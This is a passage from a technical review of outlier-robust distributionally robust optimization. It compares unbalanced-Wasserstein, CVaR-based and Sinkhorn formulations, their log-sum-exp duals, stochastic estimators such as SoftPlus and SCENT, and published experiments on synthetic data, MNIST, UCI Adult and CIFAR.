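3. It updates every slope aᵢ from the raw data, outliers included.

The last step is safe because a bad point affects only its own slope, and the next robust estimate treats that point's contribution as corrupt.

If the inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times σK‖θ*‖√ε, where θ* is now the model with the lowest worst-case loss. This bound requires the number of samples to grow like d log d/ε, but it needs no assumption about the labels. The paper criticises outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO for error bounds that grow with the dimension, but for these losses k = 1 and the outlier term of Nietert and colleagues has the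 same √ε rate. The paper's actual improvements are a sampling error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/d) and a guarantee that also covers shift after training.

The paper proposes two tests for any such method. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when there is no later shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. The method of Wang and colleagues fails the first test because, even with no shift, a radius large enough to include the clean data also lets the adversary increase the share of outliers. It fails the second because its score reduces the weight of genuine points far from the centre even when there are no outliers.

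The robust mean estimate can also find outliers that a distance score misses. The paper gives an example, aimed at DORO, in which the clean data are Gaussian in d dimensions and the outliers all lie at one point, a distance √d from the centre. For d = 1,000 that distance is 31.6. Nearly all clean points are about as far from the centre, so a distance score gives both similar scores. But if 10% of the points are outliers, the variance in the outliers' direction is 91 instead of 1, and the algorithm's first step reduces their weight.

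The drawback is that the results apply only to a narrow range of models. They do not cover neural networks or squared error, whereas the log-sum-exp formula holds for both.

### The methods side by side

In the table, f is the adversarial loss, including any score, and the dual column leaves out the terms for the radius.

| Method | What the adversary may do | Dual | Prior knowledge | Proved guarantee |
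|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced Wasserstein with a score (Wang and colleagues) | Reweight at a KL price, then move at a transport price | τ log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(f(ζᵢ)/τ)] | Score h; an upper limit on ε for the certificate | Upper bound on clean loss, given assumptions about P* |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein (Nietert and colleagues) | Delete a share ε, then move within a budget and a moment bound | μσ² + CVaR[f] | Size of the shifts, and ε or the clean spread | Excess risk of order K(ρ + √(dε)), with a matching lower bound |
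| Sinkhorn (Sun and Liu) | Spread each point's mass over destinations | λη · (1/n) Σᵢ log E_Qᵢ[exp(L/(λη))] | Reference measure | Strong duality; nothing on outliers |
| Tangent-centred Sinkhorn (Guo) | The same, in a ball centred on P̂ | The same form with a corrected cost | Finite set of data values | Strong duality and a radius that covers sampling error |
| Conditional-moment transport with one overall condition (Blanchet and colleagues) | Same as unbalanced Wasserstein, for KL | Same log-sum-exp | None built in | Strong duality; nothing on outliers |
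| Smoothed KL (Liu and colleagues) | Move within a limit, then reweight or add mass anywhere | With no movement, α − e^(−r) exp((1/n) Σᵢ log(α − ℓᵢ)), minimised over α | Largest possible loss | Bound on true loss for all models at once, from uncontaminated data |
| Robust estimation, then Wasserstein (*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*) | Corrupt a share ε before training; move inputs afterwards | E_P*[ℓ] + ρK‖θ‖, estimated robustly | ε and a limit on the clean variance | Worst-case loss within order σK‖θ*‖√ε of the best |

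## How is the log-sum-exp objective minimised?

Searching for the best destination of every training point at each update of θ is too slow for a large dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore use a stochastic method that handles one training point per update. It minimises the objective without the logarithm, which has the same minimiser when λ and β are fixed:

A(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(f_λ(ζᵢ)/τ).

The gradient of a randomly drawn term equals, on average, the gradient of A.

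### One training point at a time

Each update in the algorithm of Wang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Draw a training point ζ at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Search for a destination z that approximately maximises L(θ, ξ) − λc(ξ, ζ) under the current θ.
3. Compute g = (1/τ) · exp((L(θ, z) − λc(z, ζ))/τ) · ∇L(θ, z), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.
4. Replace θ with θ − ηg, where η is the step size (or learning rate). If the result lies outside the permitted set Θ, move it to the nearest point of Θ.

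Step 3 can treat z as fixed, although the best destination changes with θ, because of Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the gradient of a maximum. The outlier score appears only in the exponential, where it makes the update smaller.

In the ten-point example at τ = 10, if all gradients have the same norm, an update on the outlier moves the model 7.4 times as far as an update on an ordinary point. If the outlier has a score of 30, its update moves the model only 0.37 times as far as an ordinary point's.

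### The convergence guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that after T updates with η = 1/√T, the average gap between A(θ) and its minimum is of order 1/√T + δ, where δ is the largest distance between z and an exact maximiser. The δ term does not shrink as T grows, so an inaccurate search in step 2 limits the final accuracy.

The theorem assumes that L is convex in θ and that L − λc is concave in ξ and bounded above by B. It also assumes that Θ is convex with finite diameter R. The gradient of L with respect to θ must have norm at most B₂ and change smoothly with ξ, and both L and c must be Lipschitz in ξ. The proof uses concavity only to make step 2 feasible, so the bound still holds if another method finds a near-maximiser.

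The main part of the bound is

(R² + C₀²)/(2√T), with C₀ = (B₂/τ) · exp(B/τ).

The constant on δ also contains exp(B/τ), although in the printed version one term has exp(B) instead and another omits a factor of λ. Wang and colleagues state the result for the sum of the exponentials, but the gradient at a single random point is an estimate of the gradient of their average, and the error for the sum is n times as large. None of these mistakes changes the rate.

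The exponential constant matters more than the rate when the temperature is low. To see its effect in units of loss, let V* be the lowest log-sum-exp that any model reaches. With the best fixed step size and an exact inner search, the log-sum-exp of the averaged parameters exceeds V* by at most

R B₂ · exp((B − V*)/τ)/√T.

Suppose R B₂ = 20, B = 21 and V* = 1. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the bound requires about 800 updates at τ = 60, the temperature in the regression experiments. It requires 22,000 at τ = 10, 1.2 million at τ = 5 and about 10²⁰ at τ = 1. Actual runs may need far fewer updates, but the theorem's guarantee is not useful at low temperatures.

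### Overflow and very uneven steps

In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, exp(x) is too large to store once x exceeds about 88.7. The exponential in step 3 therefore overflows when an adversarial loss exceeds about 88.7τ, which is about 17.7 at τ = 0.2. In double precision, the limit on x is about 709.8.

Training becomes difficult well before that. An untrained classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or 2.30. At τ = 0.2, exp(loss/τ) is then 100,000, and the factor 1/τ makes the update 500,000 times as large as in ordinary training. Once the loss has fallen to 0.5, the update is only 61 times as large. A learning rate small enough for the start of training is therefore far too small later.

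Subtracting a constant α from every adversarial loss divides all the exponentials by exp(α/τ) and leaves the minimiser unchanged. The natural choice for α is the log-sum-exp itself, which makes the rescaled exponentials average one, but computing it requires a pass over the whole dataset for every new θ.

### Why small batches give the wrong gradient

Keeping the logarithm solves the scaling problem because the gradient is then Σᵢ wᵢ ∇f_λ(ζᵢ), where the exponential weights wᵢ sum to one. But the denominator of each weight is a sum over all n points, so computing the exact gradient requires all n searches.

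A common shortcut is to compute the weights within a small random batch of points. The resulting gradient is biased, meaning its average over batches differs from the true gradient. If the batch has only one point, that point always has a weight of one, and the method reduces to ordinary training on the adversarial losses.

The next table gives the outlier's average weight in the ten-point example at τ = 10, for batches drawn without replacement.

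| Batch size | Outlier's weight, no score | Outlier's weight, score of 30 | Average log-sum-exp, no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 5.12 |
| 10 (all points) | 0.45 | 0.04 | 5.94 |

Small batches weaken the adversary, so an outlier without a score does less harm. They also weaken the score, which has no effect when each batch contains one point and that point is not moved.

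Larger batches reduce the bias but use more samples per step. *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier analyses for convex problems, which found that the shortcut needs batches of order 1/e and about 1/e³ samples in total to reach an error of e. The paper also cites a proof that any estimate of these weights from a sampled subset must be biased.

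### Capping the weights

Gladin and colleagues change the penalty on reweighting instead of the estimate. Write t = n wᵢ for the factor by which the adversary multiplies a point's weight. The KL penalty is the average of t log t − t + 1 over the training points. Their replacement, the Safe KL divergence, averages

t log t + 1 + ((1 − ρ_s t)/ρ_s) · log(1 − ρ_s t)

for t between 0 and 1/ρ_s, and is infinite above that. The parameter ρ_s lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the radius ρ. As ρ_s goes to zero, the formula tends to the KL penalty.

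With this penalty, the training objective becomes

min over θ and α of { α − τ + (τ/ρ_s) · (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + ρ_s exp((f_λ(ζᵢ) − α)/τ)) }.

The function log(1 + eˣ), called SoftPlus, behaves like eˣ when x is very negative and like x when x is large, so software can compute it without overflow. The new variable α now keeps the weights on a sensible scale, as the logarithm did before.

The objective is again an average with one term per point, so a single random point gives an unbiased gradient. If u = (f_λ(ζ) − α)/τ, the update multiplies the point's gradient by

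r = eᵘ/(1 + ρ_s eᵘ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ_s. The derivative with respect to α is 1 − r, so α rises after a point with r above one and falls after a point with r below one. It settles where the factors average one.

The cost of the change is an approximation error. The new minimum over α is never above the true log-sum-exp. It falls short by at most

−τ [ρ_s/2 + log(1 − ρ_s κ)], with κ = n Σᵢ wᵢ²,

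provided that ρ_s κ < 1. Here κ measures how concentrated the KL weights are. It is 1 when they are equal and n when one point has everything. In the ten-point example κ is 2.37, and at ρ_s = 0.01 the bound allows an error of 0.19. The actual objective is 5.82 instead of 5.94, and the outlier's weight is 0.44 instead of 0.45. At ρ_s = 0.1 the approximation is cruder, with an objective of 4.79 and a weight of 0.36.

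The cap mainly limits the size of individual updates and does not protect the model against a typical share of outliers. If outliers make up 10% of the data, their share of the total weight can grow at most tenfold, from 10% to 100%, so a cap of 100 hardly limits their influence.

### The link to CVaR

Safe KL puts the same kind of cap on the weights as CVaR, plus a smooth penalty below the cap. Gladin and colleagues prove that the SoftPlus objective lies between

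CVaR + τ(log ρ_s − 1) and CVaR + τ(log ρ_s − 1 + 1/ρ_s),

where CVaR is the average over the worst share ρ_s. At a fixed ρ_s, both ends tend to CVaR as τ goes to zero. At a fixed τ, the objective tends to the log-sum-exp as ρ_s goes to zero. The CVaR of Nietert and colleagues and the log-sum-exp of Wang and colleagues are thus limits of one family.

Work on smoothing CVaR has produced similar formulas. Gladin and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Soma and Yoshida with the same function, up to a constant. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) smooths CVaR with a Fermi–Dirac binary entropy. The generator of safe KL is also a binary entropy of ρ_s t, plus terms that are linear in t.

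### Faster rates and an exact alternative

For losses that are convex in θ, Gladin and colleagues bound the error of the SoftPlus method after T updates by a term of order 1/(ρ_s√T) plus 2ρ_s κ. Here losses are measured in units of τ, and κ is now its largest value over all models. A smaller ρ_s reduces the approximation error but permits larger, noisier updates. The best choice of ρ_s gives a bound of order T^(−1/4), so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many updates.

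*Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates* (Iashchinskaia and Gladin, 2026) improves this rate to T^(−1/2) with ρ_s = 1/√T, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many updates. Near the optimum, the factors average one and their average square is at most about 1.3κ. The updates there are therefore much less noisy than the earlier proof assumes, since it allows every update to be as large as the cap.

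Neither bound contains exp(B/τ) directly. For a finite dataset, κ is at most n, and the other constants in the sharper bound grow only polynomially as τ falls. However, the sharper bound requires losses that are twice differentiable in θ, which excludes absolute error and the hinge loss. The slower T^(−1/4) result covers both.

Wei and colleagues keep the exact log-sum-exp. Their method, SCENT, also introduces α but maintains exp(α/τ) as a running average of the exponentials it has seen:

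new exp(α/τ) = (1 − m) · old exp(α/τ) + m · exp(f_λ(ζ)/τ).

The share m depends on a step size and on the current α. The software stores only α and computes the update with logarithms, which avoids overflow. An infinite step size makes m = 1, so the method discards all earlier points. Wei and colleagues show that this case is the biased batch shortcut.

For convex problems, SCENT has an error of order T^(−1/2) with no approximation parameter to tune. Iashchinskaia and Gladin object that its general guarantee depends on noise accumulated during the run, so a user cannot calculate the bound in advance.

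### A test on noisy digits

Gladin and colleagues compared their method with that of Wang and colleagues on the unbalanced-transport objective, without an outlier score. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and corrupted 25% of the labels with noise that depends on the image. The model was a small neural network with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 units. Each method trained the network for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on batches of 32 images, with its best learning rate from a grid between 10⁻⁹ and 10.

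The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final log-sum-exp value at λ = 1 over five runs. Lower values are better.

| Temperature τ | Exponentials without the logarithm (Wang and colleagues) | SoftPlus with ρ_s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.78 ± 0.01 | 1.28 ± 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.22 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |

For comparison, a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image scores 2.30 at any temperature. At τ = λ = 1, the original method diverged within the first epoch at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed 0.0001, while the SoftPlus method with ρ_s = 0.1 trained stably at 0.01.

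The advantage over the original method depends on ρ_s. At τ = λ = 5, setting ρ_s to 0.01 gave 0.26, worse than the original method's 0.17, while setting it to 1 gave 0.09. When ρ_s = 1, no factor can exceed one, and the factors must average one, so no reweighting is possible. That run therefore comes close to minimising the average adversarial loss, which is a good approximation at a high temperature. At τ = 0.2 and λ = 1, setting ρ_s to 1 gave 5.23, worse than the constant predictor. Gladin and colleagues recommend ρ_s = 0.1 for most cases and 0.01 for low temperatures.

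A lower objective here means a better fit to partly wrong labels. Without a score, the log-sum-exp is at least the average training loss, so a value of 0.12 with a quarter of the labels wrong implies an average loss of at most 0.48 on the wrong labels. The geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave those labels was therefore about 0.62 or more, which means the network had largely learned the errors.

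Gladin and colleagues also measured prediction quality on test images in a harder experiment, with 85% label noise and again without a score. For each metric, they report the best value over all pairs of τ and λ.

| Test metric | Exponentials without the logarithm | SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 1.29 ± 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 41% ± 4 | 34% ± 2 |
| Accuracy on the worst class | 3% ± 1 | 7% ± 3 |
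| Area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The SoftPlus method did better on the worst class and at ranking predictions, but it classified fewer images correctly overall. Choosing the best settings on the test set inflates both methods' results. The experiment supports the claim that SoftPlus optimises the objective better, but gives only mixed evidence that better optimisation produces a better classifier.

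The choice of gradient estimate had a modest effect in tests with reweighting alone. On the California housing data, the batch shortcut and SoftPlus performed similarly with batches of 1,000 points, but SoftPlus usually reached a lower objective with smaller batches. In an income prediction task with training data mostly from California and test data mostly from Mississippi, the root-mean-square error on the worst-off racial group fell from about 75,800 to 74,700 at ρ_s = 0.1.

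### When the search for a destination can fail

SoftPlus and SCENT handle the outer average, but both still require the adversarial loss of each sampled point. Wang and colleagues note in their paper on federated learning that gradient methods find this loss efficiently when L is concave in the data point and the transport cost is convex. Many common losses are not concave in the data point.

With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − 4x), λ = 1, a squared cost and no score, a point with label +1 at x = 0.5 has zero loss, and the loss is flat around it. A gradient search that starts there never moves and returns an adversarial loss of 0. But moving the point to x = −1.5 raises the loss to 7 at a transport cost of 4, so the true adversarial loss is 3. At τ = 1, the point therefore gets an exponential factor of 1 instead of about 20. It also contributes no gradient, because the loss does not depend on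 the parameters where the search stopped.

The hinge loss is the larger of two linear functions, so the user can solve the inner problem by maximising each function minus the cost, which is a concave problem, and keeping the better result. The same method works for absolute error. For the logistic loss with a squared cost and a squared-distance score, the inner problem is concave whenever ‖θ‖² ≤ 8(λ + λ₂). Wang and colleagues' logistic experiments use λ = 10 and λ₂ = 1, which gives a limit of 88. The true parameter vector has a squared length of 100, so the condition narrowly fails at the true model.

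No such decomposition is practical for neural networks. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most M, a squared cost makes the inner problem concave once 2λ ≥ M. But M can be very large, and the network in the MNIST test has no finite M because its ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) have kinks. A large λ also restricts the adversary to small movements, which defeats part of the purpose of the transport cost.

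Gladin and colleagues ran five steps of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for each inner search and found that the value had stopped improving by then. However, the search may have reached only a local maximum. If the computed adversarial loss is too low by Δ, the exponential factor is too small by a factor of exp(Δ/τ), so such errors distort the weights more at lower temperatures τ.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ either, so none of the convergence theorems above applies to the MNIST runs. Their final values also depend on the initialisation and the learning rate, so a difference between two methods may be due to these as well as to their objectives.

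## What have the experiments shown?

At NeurIPS 2024, Wang and colleagues presented the first tests of the method on data with outliers. They used only synthetic data, so they knew which points were outliers and could evaluate every model on clean data. In each test, the clean inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution, 10% of the training points were outliers, and the results were averaged over ten runs. They compared the method with plain Wasserstein DRO, which cannot reweight points, and in most tests also with the outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO of Nietert and colleagues, which lets the adversary delete a fixed share of the data.

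### Linear regression

The regression task has ten inputs, and the clean output is an exact linear function of them, apart from a constant shift in the training data. The outliers have their inputs multiplied by 8 and their outputs by −64, so they nearly follow a different linear function, with coefficients −8 times the true ones. The loss is again the absolute error and the score is again a distance, with λ = 10, β = 6 and λ₂ = 5. The table gives the excess risk, with the running time in brackets.

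| Training points | Plain Wasserstein DRO | Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Unbalanced Wasserstein with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.230 (0.1 s) | 0.103 (0.4 s) | 0.060 (2.7 s) |
| 200 | 2.298 (0.2 s) | 0.064 (1.3 s) | 0.040 (3.4 s) |
| 2,000 | 0.441 (3.3 s) | 0.050 (29.8 s) | 0.038 (4.7 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.352 (28.9 s) | 0.033 (1,439 s) | 0.033 (11.9 s) |
| 20,000 | 0.380 (111 s) | no result (over 12,000 s) | 0.031 (22.2 s) |

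If the true coefficient vector has length 1, the excess risk is about 0.80 times the distance between the fitted and true vectors. With 80 points, that distance is about 0.08 for the new method, 0.13 for the outlier-robust one and 4 for plain Wasserstein DRO. The new method's lead over the outlier-robust one is modest and disappears at 10,000 points.

Plain Wasserstein DRO improves with more data because the outliers at scale 8 pull slightly less hard than the clean points (0.8 against 0.9 in the earlier calculation). Its excess risk depends heavily on the outlier scale, rising from 0.141 at scale 4 to 6.371 at scale 12, where the outliers pull harder than the clean points. The new method's excess risk stays between 0.058 and 0.063 at scales 4, 8 and 12, and the outlier-robust method's stays between 0.103 and 0.125.

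The score easily separates the planted outliers from the clean points. A typical outlier lies about 57 units from the centre and a typical clean point about 3.3, so at these settings the outlier gets about 3% of a clean point's weight. Deleting every point more than 8 units from the true centre would remove fewer than one in a thousand clean points and miss fewer than one in a thousand outliers. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with deletion followed by ordinary training, so the test does not show that the KL penalty is needed for these results. It also gives little evidence about transport, because near the true model the adversary moves no points at these settings.

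### Classification

The classification data also have ten input variables, with 100 training points. A linear rule without noise determines each label. To create an outlier, Wang and colleagues keep a point's label but multiply its input by −C, which puts it far out on the wrong side of the boundary. They also shift every training input by 1 in one direction. Training uses the hinge loss with a quadratic score, a squared transport cost, λ = 10, β = 2 and λ₂ = 1. The table gives the accuracy on clean data, with the excess risk in brackets.

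| Scale C | Plain Wasserstein DRO | Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Unbalanced Wasserstein with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% (0.628) | 72% (0.627) | 92% (0.298) |
| 10 | 66% (0.722) | 79% (0.560) | 93% (0.295) |
| 30 | 68% (0.637) | 90% (0.341) | 96% (0.241) |
| 100 | 56% (0.872) | 97% (0.191) | 95% (0.240) |

The new method has a large advantage when the outliers are moderately far away and a small disadvantage when they are extreme. Wang and colleagues explain that the outlier-robust method filters points with CVaR, which only works if the outliers are well separated from the other points. In the new method, the score at a typical outlier is already about 360 at C = 6, while the temperature is 20. Such an outlier has less than a millionth of a clean point's weight unless the model's coefficients are large, so the new method also nearly deletes distant points.

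The new method's lead over the outlier-robust method shrinks again with more data. In a separate run, the new method's accuracy rises from 96% at 80 points to 98% at 10,000, while the outlier-robust method's rises from 80% to 97%. Plain Wasserstein DRO falls from 65% to 30%, which is worse than guessing.

The new method's excess risk does not fall with more data. It is 0.227 at 80 points and 0.295 at 20,000, although accuracy rises from 96% to 99%. The likely reason is that robust training keeps the parameter vector short, because a longer vector lets the adversary raise the loss more by moving points. On perfectly separable data, a longer vector would bring the hinge loss closer to zero but would not change the accuracy, which depends only on the vector's direction.

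The logistic regression test shows the same pattern. Labels are now random, with probabilities set by a true parameter vector of length 10. Across outlier scales from 4 to 30, the new method's accuracy is 92% to 93%, against 56% to 73% for plain Wasserstein DRO. The true model would be right about 94.5% of the time, so there is little accuracy left to gain. The new method's loss is 0.39 to 0.48, compared with about 0.13 for the true model, so its predicted probabilities are much poorer than its classifications. Plain Wasserstein DRO has a loss between 0.98 and 1.50, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives both labels equal probability. Wang and colleagues did not run the outlier-robust method on this task.

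### Running time

On regression with 20,000 points, the new method took 22 seconds, while the outlier-robust method had not finished after 12,000 seconds. The new method was slower on small datasets, taking 2.7 seconds at 80 points against 0.4 seconds for the outlier-robust method. It became faster somewhere between 200 and 2,000 points. All the runs were on one laptop processor.

The differences in these times reflect the solvers as well as the objectives. Wang and colleagues trained their own model with the stochastic method, which stops after a chosen number of updates. They solved both rival problems with GUROBI, a commercial solver that looks for an optimal solution and must handle more constraints as the dataset grows. In the regression test, their method also skips the search for a destination.

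Wang and colleagues argue that the CVaR objective can be optimized with a stochastic method, but that this is difficult because estimates of its gradient are usually biased. The bias disappears if the method also updates the threshold α in the dual formula, because the objective is then an average with one term per data point, as in the SoftPlus method. The timings show that the log-sum-exp objective scales well, but until someone runs the same kind of stochastic method on both objectives, they don't show that the CVaR objective must scale badly.

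### Choosing λ, β and λ₂

For classification at C = 10, Wang and colleagues tried 42 combinations of λ from 1 to 80 and β from 0.1 to 100. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 95%. They emphasise the stable region, with λ between 5 and 20 and β between 0.5 and 20, where accuracy stays at 90% or more. The temperature, τ = λβ, explains most of the variation in accuracy.

| Temperature τ | Combinations | Accuracy |
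|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.5 | 7 | 65% to 91% |
| 4 to 160 | 19 | 91% to 95% |
| 200 to 8,000 | 16 | 47% to 91% |

The good range of temperatures depends on the scores. With λ₂ = 1, a typical outlier scores about 1,000, while clean points score about 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. At a temperature of 8,000, an outlier gets almost 90% as much weight as a clean point, so the scores barely affect the weights and the outliers ruin the model.

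A very low temperature creates the opposite problem, because it turns small differences between the scores of clean points into large differences in weight. At λ = 10 and β = 0.1, the weights are about as concentrated as if only six of the 90 clean points counted, and accuracy is 77%. With the same λ and β = 2, nearly all the clean points count, and accuracy is 94%.

As a practical rule, the temperature should be at least the typical spread of scores among ordinary points, and several times smaller than the gap between their scores and those of the suspected outliers. The regression results fit this rule. An outlier's score in those experiments exceeds its extra loss by about 210, and the excess risk stays between 0.055 and 0.064 across the tested temperatures, which range from 6 to 120.

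λ also controls how far the adversary moves points, so the choice of λ and β can go in this order:

1. Choose λ₂ so that the score outweighs the extra loss of a distant outlier. For absolute error, it must exceed ‖θ̄‖, as the earlier test without a score showed.
2. Choose λ according to how much the inputs may shift after training. Wang and colleagues note that a large λ gives less protection against such shifts.
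3. Set β = τ/λ, with τ in the range above. Wang and colleagues also warn against a very small β, which lets in many unlikely distributions.

The user can detect a badly chosen temperature from the weights wᵢ of the data points under the trained model, without knowing which points are outliers. If the temperature is too low, a few points carry most of the weight, and the concentration κ = n Σᵢ wᵢ² is far above 1. If it is too high, the points with the highest scores have nearly the same weight as the others. Loss on held-out data is a less reliable guide, because those data contain outliers too. Leaving out the largest losses when comparing settings can reduce this problem, but it also removes genuine points that are hard to fit.

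The grid also offers a rough test of whether moving points helps. Four combinations have a temperature of 40, so they differ mainly in λ, and a lower λ makes it easier for the adversary to move points. The accuracy is 95% at λ = 80, 94% at λ = 20, 93% at λ = 5 and 91% at λ = 1. It falls as points become easier to move, even though the training inputs had been shifted, which is the kind of change that the transport cost should help with. The differences are small for an average of ten runs, but they give no evidence that moving points helps.

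### Federated learning

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the federated version of the method on three synthetic clients with 100, 200 and 500 points. Each point had five features, and each client's data were centred at a different place. They replaced 10%, 5% and 10% of the points with outliers, scaled up by factors of 7 to 9, and shifted the remaining points slightly. The model was a logistic regression with a quadratic score.

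The experiments compared the method with three federated learning methods that do not account for outliers. Agnostic federated learning trains for the worst-case mixture of clients' data, Wasserstein federated learning guards against distribution shifts measured by transport cost, and group distributionally robust federated learning combines the two. The table gives the accuracy on clean data.

| Method | Overall | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
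|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 61.5% | 61.9% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| Wasserstein | 77.1% | 69.2% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Group distributionally robust | 74.5% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| Unbalanced Wasserstein with a score | 95.4% | 84.6% | 91.3% | 99.2% |

The overall figure weights each client by its size, so the largest client dominates it. The new method performs best on all three clients, but it was not compared with ordinary training or with any method designed for outliers.

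Wang and colleagues also moved the centre used in the score away from the true mean. Accuracy stayed high for offsets of up to five standard deviations in either direction. The result supports the earlier argument that a rough centre is good enough when the outliers are far away, but it does not cover outliers close to the clean data.

The second test is the only one by either team on real records with naturally occurring outliers. It uses the UCI Adult dataset, which has 32,561 training and 16,281 test records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues split the data into three clients by race. The client sizes they report add up to 34,188, more than the training set, and they do not explain the difference.

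Almost everyone with a capital gain above $20,000 has a high income, so the few with a low-income label were treated as suspected outliers. The score is large for exactly these records.

| Method | Accuracy | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.1% | 0.37 |
| Agnostic | 81.7% | 0.44 |
| Wasserstein | 76.7% | 0.64 |
| Group distributionally robust | 79.5% | 0.61 |
| Unbalanced Wasserstein with a score | 84.6% | 0.34 |

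The gain over ordinary training is 1.5 percentage points, or about 240 more correct predictions on the test set. All three other robust methods did worse than ordinary training, as the DRO methods did on COMPAS. About three quarters of the people in the dataset have a low income, so always predicting a low income would be about as accurate as the Wasserstein method.

This test is closer to practice than the synthetic ones, but it has the same gap. Wang and colleagues wrote the score after looking at the data, and it picks out a small group of records by a simple rule. They did not compare their method with deleting those records and training an ordinary model on the rest, so it is unclear how much of the 1.5 points comes from the distance and how much from the rule. They also do not show that the flagged labels are wrong. A low-income label on a person with a large capital gain may be a recording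 error or a rare but correct case.

### Image classifiers under attack

Birrell and Ebrahimi tested the same kind of dual against adversarial attacks, where it helps to give high-loss images extra weight. Their training images contain no planted outliers.

The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small colour images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, their best result was 51.8%, against 49.9% for the best earlier method, UDR-TRADES, which does not reweight images. But their accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 80.8% against 84.4%.

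That comparison changes two things at once, because UDR-TRADES also uses a softer transport cost. Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to each of three existing methods without changing the transport cost, so the next table isolates the effect of reweighting. Each cell gives accuracy without reweighting, then with it.

| Existing method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, no attack |
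|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 48.4% → 48.6% | 81.7% → 80.3% | 41.9% → 43.8% | 73.5% → 70.5% |
| TRADES | 49.1% → 51.8% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 46.7% → 49.9% | 68.1% → 67.1% |
| MART | 48.2% → 50.6% | 81.9% → 81.0% | 44.8% → 50.2% | 68.1% → 65.5% |

Reweighting raised accuracy under attack in all six cases and lowered accuracy on unaltered images in five. The exception was TRADES on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose by 2.7 points. The table has one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each figure is about half a point, so the 0.2-point gain for UDR on CIFAR-10 could be chance, but most of the other gains are too large for that.

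Birrell and Ebrahimi do not state whether these runs used the KL divergence or an α-divergence, so the numbers may not come from the log-sum-exp that KL produces. On MNIST, both versions reached about 98.1% accuracy under a standard attack called PGD, compared with 97.1% for training on PGD-altered images alone. When Birrell and Ebrahimi gradually switched off the reweighting in the α-divergence version, accuracy fell both with and without an attack.

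These results are good evidence that the reweighting does what the theory predicts, but not that the method resists outliers, because Birrell and Ebrahimi did not run experiments with wrong labels in the training data.

### Tests by other groups

Wang and colleagues did not release the code for their 2024 experiments, saying that the paper's main contribution is theoretical. The only outside test of their objective so far seems to be by Gladin and colleagues, who trained on MNIST with artificial label noise. They did not use an outlier score, so their test does not show whether the full method resists outliers. No outside group seems to have tried the full method on data with naturally occurring outliers.

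However, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) independently tests the outlier-robust rival on nearly the same regression task, with 20% outliers of the same form instead of 10%, and averages over 50 runs. It sets the radius of each Wasserstein method by cross-validation, using a loss that leaves out the worst-fitting held-out points. This comparison is easier to trust because Wang and colleagues do not report how they chose the radii for the rival methods.

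The outlier-robust method does worst at moderate outlier scales and recovers only when the outliers are very far away. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in classification, for the same reason: moderately distant outliers distort the data but don't stand out enough to be filtered. The method works reasonably well in low dimensions but loses its advantage as the dimension grows. Plain Wasserstein DRO barely improves with more data because, with 20% outliers, the outliers have more influence than the clean points at any scale above 4.

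The paper's own method needs no score. It replaces each model's average training loss with a median of means, which splits the data at random into blocks, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of those averages. The median stays reliable as long as most blocks contain no outliers. With 20% outliers, blocks can have at most about three points, because the chance that a block of three is clean is 0.8³, just over one half. The method's excess risk stays nearly flat for outlier scales from 5 to 20, and it is clearly the best method at dimension 50.

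Nobody has run the log-sum-exp method and the median of means on the same data. The log-sum-exp method should do well on the outliers in this comparison, since they lie far from the centre. The median of means would have the advantage where outliers have a high loss but lie among the clean points.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that the ambiguity set of Wang and colleagues is better suited to outliers in the test data than to outliers in the training data, because the set describes what may happen after training. Their synthetic experiments have outliers only in the training data and test each model on clean data. A test with outliers in both the training and test data, or with a real shift between training and use, would show whether the set protects against the changes it describes.
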